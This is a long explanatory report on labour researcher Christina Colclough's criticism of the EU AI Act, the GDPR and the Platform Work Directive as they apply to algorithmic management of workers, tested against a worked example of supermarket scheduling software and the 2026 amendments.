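# Christina Colclough's critique of the EU AI Act and Europe's rules for AI at work

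## Who Christina Colclough is and which European rules she criticises

Christina Jayne Colclough is a labour researcher and former trade union official who advises unions and governments on the software employers use to manage people. She runs a consultancy, the Why Not Lab. Since 2020 she has argued in essays, interviews and a book chapter that European Union law does too little for the workers whom such software schedules, rates and sometimes dismisses. Her argument concerns three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on personal data; the AI Act, on AI systems; and the Platform Work Directive, on people who get work through apps, such as food couriers and taxi drivers. In her view, the EU regulates AI as a product for sale and personal data as an individual's concern, and neither approach gives a workforce a say over the systems that manage it.

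Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reported that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI for decisions that affect their employees' working lives. The same article cites an OECD figure that eight in ten European companies use an automated tool to manage staff. The OECD figure presumably includes tools that don't feed into decisions, which the first figure leaves out.

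### From labour research to union policy

Colclough began as an academic. She worked at FAOS, the University of Copenhagen's employment relations centre, from 2001 to the end of 2007 and coordinated two research projects before she began a doctorate, according to the centre's profile, *Christina Jayne Colclough*. She was later general secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions, then head of EU affairs at UNI Europa, before moving to UNI Global Union, the worldwide federation of service-sector unions to which UNI Europa belongs. Carnegie Council's *Christina J. Colclough* lists her title at UNI Global Union as director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade.

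Colclough's years as a researcher influenced her politics. In *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, she recalled that shop stewards and workers in Britain, France and the United States spoke of management as "they", while those in Scandinavia, Germany and the Netherlands said "we". She compares the first relationship to a boxing match, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and the second to a dance, in which the partners tread on each other's toes and renegotiate every two or three years. Her proposals for workplace technology assume the second kind of relationship. It is easier to imagine them working in Copenhagen than in a country where workers and management barely talk, though she insists that such habits can change.

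At UNI Global Union, Colclough developed policy on the future of work. She says that in 2017 she wrote what became the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and the ethics of AI, when colleagues in the movement still thought the subject "science fiction". FAOS also credits her with the text, as does her profile on the OECD's AI website, *Christina Colclough*, although such profiles often rely on information from their subjects. She and Jonnie Penn also led UNI's Young Workers' Lab, which helped create WeClock. Mozilla's Internet Health Report for 2020 describes WeClock as an app that lets workers log their own hours, travel and pay rates and control who sees the data.

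Colclough was still at UNI Global Union in September 2019, when TUC Digital Lab's *In Data We Trust?* recommended a podcast with her. By the second half of 2020 she was writing as founder of the Why Not Lab. She told Pondering AI that she had left the union to dig deeper into the subject and to offer governments and labour organisations an "alternative voice".

Colclough sat on the board of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. *Christina J. Colclough*, a profile by Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, lists her on the partnership's Steering Committee. More recently, the author notes in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025) list her on the board of the Partnership on AI, a separate organisation, and in expert networks of UNESCO and the OECD.

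Colclough is a party to this debate. The OECD lists her under trade unions, her clients are mostly unions and governments that share her outlook, and foundations or magazines close to the labour movement published most of her European texts. She does not reject AI. When people call her a Luddite, she thanks them because, in her view, the Luddites wanted machines that served people.

### The market and the labour market

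Colclough made her central claim in the April 2023 interview. She said that rules for AI, and the many lists of ethical principles, address businesses, consumers and to some extent governments, and she asked where the workers were. "We are regulating the market far more than we're regulating the labor market," she said, "in relation to digital technologies." She was speaking about digital technology in general, not about any one jurisdiction.

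While on the board of the Global Partnership on AI, Colclough had noticed governments talking more and more about certificates and standards. She heard the same language from the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. When the conversation turned to the draft AI Act, she said she read it as allowing a tool to be sold in the European market once it had a certificate. When she returned to Pondering AI in December 2023, she spoke of "a market-based regulation" and wished the EU had started instead with the GDPR and the effects of quantifying people's behaviour.

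Market law sets the conditions under which a company may sell a product, such as testing, documentation and warnings. Labour law governs the relationship between an employer and its workers, including hours, pay, dismissal, and the right of workers' representatives to receive information and to bargain. A product can meet every condition of sale and still shift power between employer and workers. Colclough sees a different limitation in data protection law. In both Europe and North America, it gives rights to individuals, but she thinks only a collective response can match systems that sort and compare people in bulk.

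Others without her union background have reached a similar view of the AI Act. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, concludes that the Act's product-safety framework fails to deal with the unequal power between employer and worker, and recommends additional workplace rules. CDT Europe (2025), a digital rights organisation, is less critical. It credits the Act with recognising the risks of AI at work and creating specific obligations to protect workers, "with varying levels of success".

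"Far more" is a judgement, not a measurement, and Europe's older labour law on working time, safety and consultation still applies when a computer draws up the rota. The claim is also slightly out of date, because Colclough made it more than a year before the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, a labour law about digital technology that covers one part of the workforce.

### What happens when a supermarket buys a scheduling system

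Suppose a supermarket chain buys scheduling software from a vendor. The software uses past sales, employees' availability and clock-in records to predict how many people each shop needs each hour and to draw up the rota. It also scores every employee's reliability and offers the better shifts to those who score well. A shop manager glances at the result and approves it.

This is algorithmic management, the use of software to do or support a manager's tasks, such as hiring, scheduling, monitoring, rating, disciplining or dismissing workers. The rota counts even though the manager approved it, because the definition includes software that only supports a decision. The reliability score is an inference, a score, profile or prediction that software derives from data about a person. No one at the supermarket typed it in, and the cashier may not know it exists.

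Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The supermarket is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. A chain that wrote its own scheduling software would be both. The cashier is neither, and although the Act mentions workers and their representatives, it assigns most of its duties along the supply chain.

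Companies usually buy their AI systems from vendors. Colclough told Pondering AI that, according to well-informed people, 90 to 96 per cent of the AI systems companies use are third-party products. The figure is second-hand, and she concedes that a firm estimate is hard to find, but her point would hold even if the share were much lower. Employers and workers used to settle matters between themselves. Now a vendor is involved too, and the Internet Health Report notes that the employer may have only limited rights to alter the vendor's software.

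Inside the company, it is then often unclear which department is responsible for a system. Senior executives decide to have one, the IT department chooses and buys it, and human resources has to work with it without knowing what instructions it contains. Colclough calls this "managerial fuzz". One chief executive told her that his company's managers had no time to learn how to govern such tools, because a new one arrived every four months on average. For a scheduling tool, she wants the company to tell its workers which department is responsible, how that department assesses the tool, when they can give their opinion and where they can report harm. This is part of a broader idea she calls co-governance, in which workers' representatives and management assess a system together before the company introduces it and regularly afterwards.

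If the chain has shops in both Denmark and Spain, it also matters whether a law is an EU regulation or a directive. A regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, so the chain faces the same text in both countries. A directive, such as the Platform Work Directive, sets aims that each state must write into its own law by a deadline, so the Danish and Spanish versions may differ in wording and strength.

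### The three laws

The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It binds nearly every organisation that handles such data, from hospitals to advertisers, and gives people rights against the organisations that handle their data. Employees have these rights as individuals, just as customers do.

The AI Act followed in 2024. It regulates AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU according to their risk, banning some practices and allowing high-risk systems only if they meet set requirements. Most systems for recruiting and managing workers are on the high-risk list. Seyfarth's *Workplace AI*, a law firm's note for employers, lists recruitment, task allocation, performance monitoring and decisions on the terms or end of a job among the uses that may qualify. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, notes that an American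 company may come under the Act by assessing job candidates in the EU, and that the European Commission's draft guidelines count freelancers and contractors as workers for this purpose. Colclough's chief objection is that the Act lets providers of workplace systems check their own compliance. After adopting the Act, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

The Platform Work Directive, also of 2024, aims to improve conditions for people who work through digital labour platforms, whether employed or self-employed. It covers their employment status and the platforms' use of algorithmic management, and it gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its aims into national law. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), a Yale Law Journal article, says the three laws together have made the EU the leader in digital rights, but that the specific rights for workers apply to people whose labour "a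 platform" mediates.

The GDPR therefore protects the supermarket's cashier, and the AI Act very probably does too, because the software scores individuals. The directive does not protect her, though it would protect a courier who delivers the shop's groceries through an app.

### Her main texts

Colclough has written about these laws at different stages of their development, and her comments on the AI Act in particular differ by date.

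- **2020, two essays.** Social Europe's *Workers’ rights* carries no date in its text but discusses that year's European court ruling against the EU-US Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers. Here she sets out co-governance and the data life cycle at work, her division of workplace data use into stages from collection to deletion or sale. *Towards Workers’ Data Collectives*, of 22 October 2020, goes a step further. Once unions have won rights over data, she proposes, workers should pool it in a body with an elected board, which could for instance compare hours worked with hours paid in order to detect wage theft. She admits that the legal structures for this hardly exist. Dencik (2024), in *What do data rights do for workers*, cites Colclough's work of that year for the idea that data rights are labour's "new frontier", and warns that they can also distract unions from broader structural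 change.

- **April and December 2023, two interviews with Pondering AI.** The first is the fullest statement of her case against the AI Act, and it concerns a draft. The European Parliament had not yet voted on its amendments, and the text changed before adoption. The final Act, for example, requires some deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of the harm that a system could do to people's rights, which the Commission's original proposal did not contain. The second interview is a short year-end conversation.

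- **About 2024, an article for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung**, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats. *Protecting Workers’ Rights in Digitalised Workplaces* is undated, but Colclough writes of the AI Act as adopted and of a new European political cycle as just beginning. She calls for a separate law on AI at work and offers three principles for it.

- **November 2025, a chapter with Hannah Johnston**, a professor of human resources management at York University in Toronto, in Vinge and Fjaestad's book. The subject is public procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies. Colclough and Johnston propose six principles for contracts on digital systems, among them inclusive governance (another of her names for co-governance) and a ban on suppliers selling the data they gather. The tone towards EU law is more practical than in 2023. They build on two articles of the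 AI Act, and they credit the GDPR with "some sound data protection rights" while objecting that it leaves the trade in data untouched.

- **3 June 2026, an article with Jan Willem Goudriaan and Simon Vinge.** Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026) takes the procurement argument to a wider audience. The authors put public purchasing at more than 14 per cent of EU GDP and maintain that existing law already lets public bodies attach conditions on rights, transparency and the environment. The European Federation of Public Service Unions, which Goudriaan heads, sponsored the piece.

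Turning to procurement gives unions something to negotiate without waiting for new legislation on AI at work. However, procurement covers only what public bodies buy, so this approach would not apply to the supermarket's scheduling software.

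## Her case that the AI Act lets workplace systems be self-assessed

Colclough's objection to the AI Act starts with certification, which she called "a market access guarantee" in her April 2023 interview with Pondering AI. A certificate suits a product that doesn't change after testing, but a machine learning system may change. Her example was ChatGPT, which may answer the same question differently tomorrow. She thought certifying such a system made sense only if someone kept checking that it still did what its maker had promised, and she thought the draft Act hardly required that.

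She also distrusts the people who write the standards behind a certificate. She called the standards bodies "99.9% industry dominated" and complained that they are closed, unrepresentative and expensive to consult. She argued that when legislators leave the detail to these bodies, decisions that should be made democratically pass to "a more or less closed group of experts", and regulation may end up in private hands.

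In Colclough's account, workers fare worst under the Act. For software that manages staff, she said, "management can self-assess" and the authorities have no right to see the assessment, while consumer-facing systems must meet other requirements. She called the difference "weird" and planned to raise it in the Danish parliament the following week.

After a company buys a system, confusion over which department is responsible for it, which she calls "managerial fuzz", makes matters worse. A technologist may not recognise a threat to human rights, and an HR manager may not know what instructions the algorithm follows or how training data differ from the system's output. Audits and impact assessments rest on the assumption that managers do know. In her experience, they are often carried out by technologists who tick yes-or-no boxes or by academics who know little about the work on the ground.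 She cited the Dutch government, which had to step down over a discriminatory system in its social services, and said that representatives of the people affected would have noticed the discrimination much earlier.

### The supermarket's software under the final Act

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has an entry for employment. In *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the entry covers task allocation only where it depends on people's behaviour or traits.

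The supermarket's scheduling software closely resembles a worked example on the European Commission's *Employment* page. The system in that example ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, refused offers and ratings, and gives the best performers the most important shifts. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and less variable pay. The Commission classes this system as high-risk. The shop manager's quick look at the rota would not change the classification, because the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation, base it on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot alter.

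Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, for instance that it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. A tool that books interview slots qualifies, but a system that profiles people never does. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which mentions both reliability and performance at work, so the supermarket's reliability score rules out the exemption. The vendor could not avoid this by selling the score and the rota as separate modules, because the draft guidelines treat modules that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

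Dropping the score altogether might take the software outside that part of the entry. Software that matched expected sales to employees' availability would not allocate work by behaviour, but it would still help decide how many hours a cashier worked that week.

With the score left in, the vendor must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document and log how it works, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. The vendor then assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes this procedure, called internal control, for every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, and employment is point 4. The vendor verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the legal requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the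 product match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

The supermarket has its own duties under *Article 26* of the AI Act. It must follow the vendor's instructions, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the supermarket has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and alert the vendor and the authorities. Before first using the system, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it.

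That last duty requires the employer only to disclose that the system exists, not to explain how the score works or ask anyone's opinion. The European Commission's *Recital 92*, which explains this duty, leaves in place any requirement to consult workers under other EU or national law. A cashier in a country with strong works councils may therefore have a real say under those other laws rather than the AI Act.

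Two further provisions help her. Article 5 bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so the vendor could not add a camera that infers cashiers' moods. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A cashier who lost most of her hours because of a low score would have a good case for an explanation, but one who was given a single dull shift probably would not.

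### Who does the assessing, and who can see it

The provider assesses the system, so Colclough was wrong to say that management does. The supermarket's management has duties later, under Article 26. An employer takes on both roles only if it builds its own software, puts its own name on someone else's or substantially modifies it. The distinction matters for unions because the document they'd want to see is held by a vendor they have no bargaining relationship with. It does little to ease concerns about independence, since the vendor has a product to sell.

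Her statement that authorities have no right of access is also wrong. The Commission's original 2021 proposal already let them obtain the provider's documentation and data. Article 74 of the final Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to the documentation and the data sets used in development, and in some cases to the source code. Breaches of the main duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for smaller firms. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. A union can complain to the market surveillance authority but cannot demand the documentation.

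Legal access is only useful if there is an authority to use it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act this summer, gives delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until an authority can inspect the self-assessments, the situation is close to what Colclough described.

Her contrast between workers and consumers is only partly right. Providers assess their own systems in nearly every area Annex III covers, including school admissions, credit scoring and border control. The exception is biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the provider needs an outside body to assess the system unless it has fully applied recognised standards. Outside assessment otherwise applies to products that can injure people, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes here between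 physical safety and other kinds of harm, so the systems used to refuse a customer a loan are self-assessed, just as workplace systems are.

The 2021 proposal contained the same rule for workplace systems, but it made an exception for credit scoring by banks, whose systems would have gone through ordinary banking supervision. Colclough may have had that exception in mind, though she gave no example.

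Article 27, which was added in the final Act, supports her argument better. It requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system, and to send the results to the authorities. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, so most private employers are exempt. For example, a bank must carry out an assessment before using AI to score its customers' creditworthiness, but not before using it to score its own employees.

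| System and user | Who checks it before sale | Fundamental rights impact assessment by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Staff scheduling with scores, supermarket | The provider | No |
| The same software, public hospital | The provider | Yes |
| Credit scoring, bank | The provider | Yes |
| Face recognition at a distance, private company | The provider if it fully applied recognised standards, otherwise an outside body | Only if the company provides a public service |
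| AI safety component in a medical device | Usually an outside body, under medical device law | No |

The GDPR, which covers staff data, may still require the supermarket to carry out an impact assessment. But lawmakers chose to leave the gap in Article 27. In June 2023, two months after Colclough's interview, the European Parliament voted for a text that would have required almost every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The text would also have required employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using such a system. In the final negotiations, lawmakers limited the first duty to the short list of deployers in Article 27 and reduced the second to a duty to inform.

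Colclough asked why anyone would exempt workplace systems from outside assessment. In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators reason that outside assessment should be limited at first because professional certifiers know product safety and these systems pose different kinds of risk. Few certifiers have tested how software affects a cashier's right to privacy. Meeting Colclough's demand on this point would not require a new law, because Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to employment systems later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough qualified bodies exist.

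### Standards, and software that changes after the sale

Her objection to certifying a changeable system confuses outputs that vary with behaviour that changes over time. A chatbot that words its answers differently each time can still be tested, just as a drug can be tested even though it affects patients differently. It is harder to certify a system whose behaviour drifts because the vendor updates it or because it keeps learning.

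The Act has rules for that case, as did the 2021 proposal. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. However, if a system continues to learn after the sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Suppose the vendor has documented that the supermarket's software will retrain every week on new clock-in records. The software can then retrain for years without a new assessment, even if the rota gradually becomes harsher on parents who can't work late, as long as the change stays within what the vendor described in advance. Monitoring should reveal this pattern, but the vendor and the employer do the monitoring, and neither has to ask the parents.

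So Colclough was too quick to say that the Act lacks continuing governance. Her better point is about who takes part in it.

Her 99.9 per cent claim about standards is a figure of speech. She also said an ISO standard costs tens of thousands of dollars. The document usually sells for a few hundred dollars, so her figure is closer to the cost of getting certified. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing a group of European standards, most of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The Act also calls for balanced representation of interests when standards bodies draw up AI standards.

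Vendors don't have to follow these standards, but they have a strong incentive to, because the law presumes that a system that follows them meets the requirements they cover. Phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data mean little to an engineer until a committee turns them into tests and thresholds. In doing so, the committee makes decisions that matter to workers and that Parliament never voted on, such as how many more errors a reliability score may make about part-time staff than about full-time staff.

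The delay of the high-risk rules is the best support for her argument about privatised regulation, because a public law waited for documents from private committees. The legislators attributed the delay partly to late standards, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise explains that companies were to have the standards before the requirements took effect. The Commission had proposed to link the new start date to its own decision that standards and other aids were available, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts, but both Parliament and Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates, which limited how long the law could wait.

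### Room for stricter labour law

Another reply to Colclough is that a product law need not provide the protections of labour law. Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements that do the same. Denmark or Spain could, for example, forbid employers to use a scheduling system until staff representatives have examined it.

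This answers the charge that the Act prevents anything better, but it doesn't protect the cashier if her parliament has passed no such law and her union is weak. Yusifli's criticism of the Act's product-safety framework also holds, even though Colclough was wrong about who performs the assessment. An outside laboratory could test the system honestly and confirm that the reliability score is accurate, and the supermarket would still decide alone what to do with it.

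The European Parliament and Council accepted in 2026 that the Act's compliance burden on businesses was "heavier than expected", and noted that mandatory AI training weighed particularly on smaller firms. Even without an outside assessment, a vendor of scheduling software has to prepare a risk management system, a technical file and a monitoring plan. An outside assessment would add fees and waiting time. That is a fair objection to requiring one, but it has less force against the demand that employers talk to their staff.

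### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The high-risk rules would have applied six days later, but they now start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

The postponement covers the classification of systems, the requirements for providers and the duties of deployers, so the supermarket's duty under the Act to inform its workers is also postponed. The ban on emotion recognition has applied since 2 February 2025 and remains in force. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is outside the postponed sections, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines "high-risk" does not apply until December 2027. A worker who invoked Article 86 before then would probably face that objection.

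The amendments left the rule on self-assessment as it was. They did loosen some duties around it:

- **Exempted systems.** A provider that uses the way out in Article 6(3) must still register its system and keep a written assessment, which authorities can request. It no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons or list the countries where the system is on sale. Outsiders will find it harder to spot a vendor that has exempted itself wrongly.
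- **Training.** Providers and deployers once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support it, with no guarantee of any particular level. For a company suffering from managerial fuzz, this relaxes the one general duty that addressed managers' knowledge, although the people who oversee a high-risk system will still need to be competent.
- **Monitoring.** The Commission will publish guidance and a voluntary template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, in place of a binding template.
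- **Sensitive data.** Deployers may now process special categories of personal data, which include health, ethnicity and trade union membership, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Such checks could expose discrimination in a rota. They also give an employer a lawful reason, under strict safeguards, to handle facts that many workers would rather it did not have.

The treatment of older systems may matter more to workers than the new date. A high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council specify that one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a vendor has lawfully sold its scheduling software to a single customer before that date, it can keep selling the same model, and neither the vendor nor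 the new customers have to meet the high-risk rules. The AI Act would not require a supermarket that bought the unchanged software in 2029 to notify its cashiers.

Most vendors change their software fairly often, so many older systems will eventually come under the rules. But the exemption gives vendors a reason to put off a redesign, or to describe one as minor. The exemption is open-ended except for public authorities and their suppliers, who must bring even unchanged high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030.

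## Her case that data protection and platform work law leave most workers short of rights

The GDPR has applied since 2018 and does not exempt older software, so the supermarket's cashier already has rights over the data used to set her rota. Colclough thinks these rights are useful but fall well short of what workers need. She builds her case on the four stages of the data life cycle at work: collection, analysis, storage and off-boarding (deletion, sale or transfer). In her 2020 essay for Social Europe, she wrote that European law met some of her demands at each stage, "though far from all".

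### Collection

Under the GDPR, the supermarket must tell the cashier what data it collects about her, why and on what legal ground, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, she can object, and it must stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. Colclough wants the shop steward to be told about new tools too, and to have the right to reject them or block some of their data sources. The GDPR gives shop stewards no such right.

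Consent doesn't give the cashier much control either. Colclough points out that people can hardly refuse when their jobs depend on agreeing. She goes too far in saying that the GDPR clearly rules out consent as a basis for processing employees' data. Its preamble discounts consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, but doesn't give employment as an example. The preamble also lets member states set conditions for employees' consent. Data protection authorities have long advised employers not to rely on consent. Employers seldom need it, because they can usually cite the employment contract, a legal duty or their legitimate interests instead.

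Colclough also wrote that companies must consult workers on the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk data processing. Article 35(9) is weaker than that, since the employer must seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, only "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial interests. Dencik and her co-authors cite the legal scholar Halefom Abraha's warning that the employer decides when consultation is appropriate. The employer also need not show staff the finished assessment. Colclough observed that very few unions had access to these assessments or even knew of them, as one would expect from such loose wording.

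Colclough recalls that the European Parliament's amendments to the draft GDPR contained much fuller rules on workers' data than the final regulation. Parliament's text of March 2014 would have banned covert surveillance of employees and stopped employers from using employment data for profiling or other secondary purposes. Lawmakers instead left specific workplace rules to the member states.

### Analysis

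Colclough thinks workers' power depends mainly on access to the inferences that software makes about them, because a score can determine who gets a shift or a bonus and who is dismissed. She wants workers to be able to see, correct, block and delete these inferences, and she describes the lack of such rights as a gap in the law. Yet in the same essay, she notes in brackets that an inference about an identifiable person is itself personal data, so GDPR rights apply to it.

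The cashier can therefore ask for her reliability score, but correcting it is harder. She may be able to prove that she clocked in at 8:58 rather than 9:08, but there is no fact to check a prediction that she will miss shifts next month against. She also can't have the score deleted while the supermarket has a lawful need for it.

Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An employer might argue that a shop manager's approval takes the rota outside this article. Three rulings since 2023 have weakened that kind of defence:

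- **April 2023.** An appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic.
- **December 2023.** The EU's Court of Justice ruled that when the German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a person's score, the calculation is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.
- **February 2025.** The same court dealt with a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a bare formula would not do. A company that pleads trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the competing interests.

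The reasoning in the SCHUFA case could also apply to a reliability score that a manager approves at a glance. The parallel is imperfect because SCHUFA is an independent agency, while a scheduling vendor usually works on the employer's behalf. The cashier would also have to show that the rota affected her significantly.

The gap in the law is therefore narrower than it looked in 2020, but these are still individual rights. The cashier can obtain her own score but not her colleagues', so she can't tell whether the software gives lower scores to part-timers or parents, which a union would want to know.

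### Storage and off-boarding

The GDPR lets an employer keep identifiable data only for as long as the purpose requires, and it restricts transfers outside the EU. Colclough feared in 2020 that trade talks at the World Trade Organization would undermine those restrictions by guaranteeing the free flow of data to countries with the weakest privacy laws. The talks have not done so so far, as the text that negotiators published in July 2024 left out rules on cross-border data flows.

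She worries more about employers selling or transferring workers' data. She wants workers to know what their employer passes on and to whom, and to be able to object or block it. The first part of that demand now has firmer legal support. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case against Austria's postal service that people can ask for the names of those who received their data, unless the company can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

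The GDPR does not ban the sale of workers' data. The seller needs a lawful ground and a purpose compatible with the one the data were collected for. If it relies on legitimate interests, each worker can object individually. Truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation, so a vendor could combine the shift records of thousands of cashiers into an anonymous staffing benchmark and sell it to other supermarkets, and neither the cashiers nor their union could use the GDPR to stop the sale.

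### National rules and collective agreements

Article 88 of the GDPR comes closest to what Colclough wants. It allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (Gaudio and Nogarede, 2025) describes how unevenly national laws protect workers. Spain and Italy require employers to disclose the logic of algorithmic management systems to workers' representatives. German works councils have co-determination rights over new technology and can bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense, but only about 45 per cent of German workers have a works council. Ireland gives workers' representatives no significant role.

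The Court of Justice has limited such rules. In March 2023, in a case about live-streamed lessons in the German state of Hesse, it held that a national rule must do more than repeat the GDPR and must include specific safeguards for workers' dignity and rights. In December 2024 it ruled that a company and its works council may not agree to data processing that breaches the GDPR's general requirements, and that judges may review such an agreement in full.

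This partly suits Colclough's plan to negotiate over each stage of the life cycle. A union can bargain for more protection than the GDPR offers, but it can't trade its members' basic data rights for higher pay. The rulings also make negotiators less sure that an existing agreement will survive in court, and Gaudio and Nogarede report particular concern about this in Germany.

### Enforcement at work

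Gaudio and Nogarede's study is the broadest recent check on whether these rights work in practice. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Chamber of Labour in Vorarlberg, an Austrian state, commissioned experts in ten EU countries to answer a questionnaire about complaints, decisions by data protection authorities, court cases and routes for collective action. Their answers cover the authorities up to the end of 2024 and the courts mostly up to September 2025.

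Most of the cases concerned cameras, work email, GPS in company vehicles or employers who had ignored requests for data. Outside the platform economy, the experts found hardly anything on algorithmic management or Article 22. Bavaria had fewer than five complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024. Similar facts could also lead to opposite results. The French authority fined Amazon €32 million over performance monitoring in its warehouses, while a German court overturned a similar initiative by Lower Saxony's authority.

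These findings don't show how often employers break the law, because no authority publishes detailed statistics on workplace cases. A low number of complaints may partly reflect a preference for labour law, which lawyers and judges know better. The study also comes from organisations close to the labour movement, and the foundation has published Colclough's own work. Still, Gaudio and Nogarede cite an OECD survey in which 69 per cent of managers in EU firms said their algorithmic systems processed no personal data about workers. That is hard to believe of software that manages staff, and employers who believe it will probably not carry out an impact assessment.

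The study also supports Colclough's complaint that the GDPR is built around individuals, although the regulation does provide a collective route for complaints. Under Article 80(1), a worker can ask a non-profit body to complain on their behalf. Article 80(2) lets member states allow such bodies to complain without being asked, but few states have done so. France recognises workers' representatives for this purpose, while Italy excludes them. When an organisation in Belgium tried to combine several individual complaints into one, the data protection authority refused. Gaudio and Nogarede found almost no use of Article 80 in employment disputes.

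The right of access has worked better. Workers in France, Germany and Ireland have used it to gather evidence for labour disputes. In 2020 a court in Palermo became the first in Italy to recognise a platform worker as an employee, and the evidence included information the worker had obtained through an access request.

### The proposal to narrow the right of access

The European Commission wants to limit this right. In November 2025 it proposed a Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI, that would amend the GDPR. An organisation could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the organisation would still have to prove its case, but only to a "reasonable level".

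Gaudio and Nogarede object that an employer could then withhold records that a worker might need in a dispute over unpaid hours. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also criticises the restriction.

Companies already have some protection against bad-faith requests. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man had signed up for an optician's newsletter and asked for his data 13 days later. The court ruled that a company may refuse a request made solely to claim compensation afterwards. As Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 240* (2026) explains, the company must show that the person intended to artificially create the conditions for a claim. A cashier who wants her clock-in records because she thinks the supermarket has underpaid her is not doing that, but under the Commission's wording, her employer could at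 least argue that her purpose was wages and not data protection.

The Commission also proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that employers could then treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

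None of this is law yet. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and that negotiations can start once Parliament has agreed its own. White notes that governments kept the existing definition of personal data, but does not mention access requests. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI*, published two days after the agreement, that the governments' text would make almost any processing of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful by default. If noyb is right, a scheduling vendor could more easily train its software on cashiers' records, although people would keep their existing right to object.

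### Whether data rights distract unions

Lina Dencik, Jessica Brand and Sarah Murphy doubt that more data rights would achieve much on their own. They reviewed six British union documents and, in 2021, interviewed senior officials from 15 unions, deliberately looking beyond platform work. Many officials wanted data rights, but several thought that strong unions could handle software like any other workplace issue. One said that a seat at the table may help a union control a system from the start, but also means the union is "sort of sanctioning its use". The researchers conclude that data rights matter most where workers already have a democratic say. Elsewhere, they can draw effort away from building union power and may legitimise oppressive technology.

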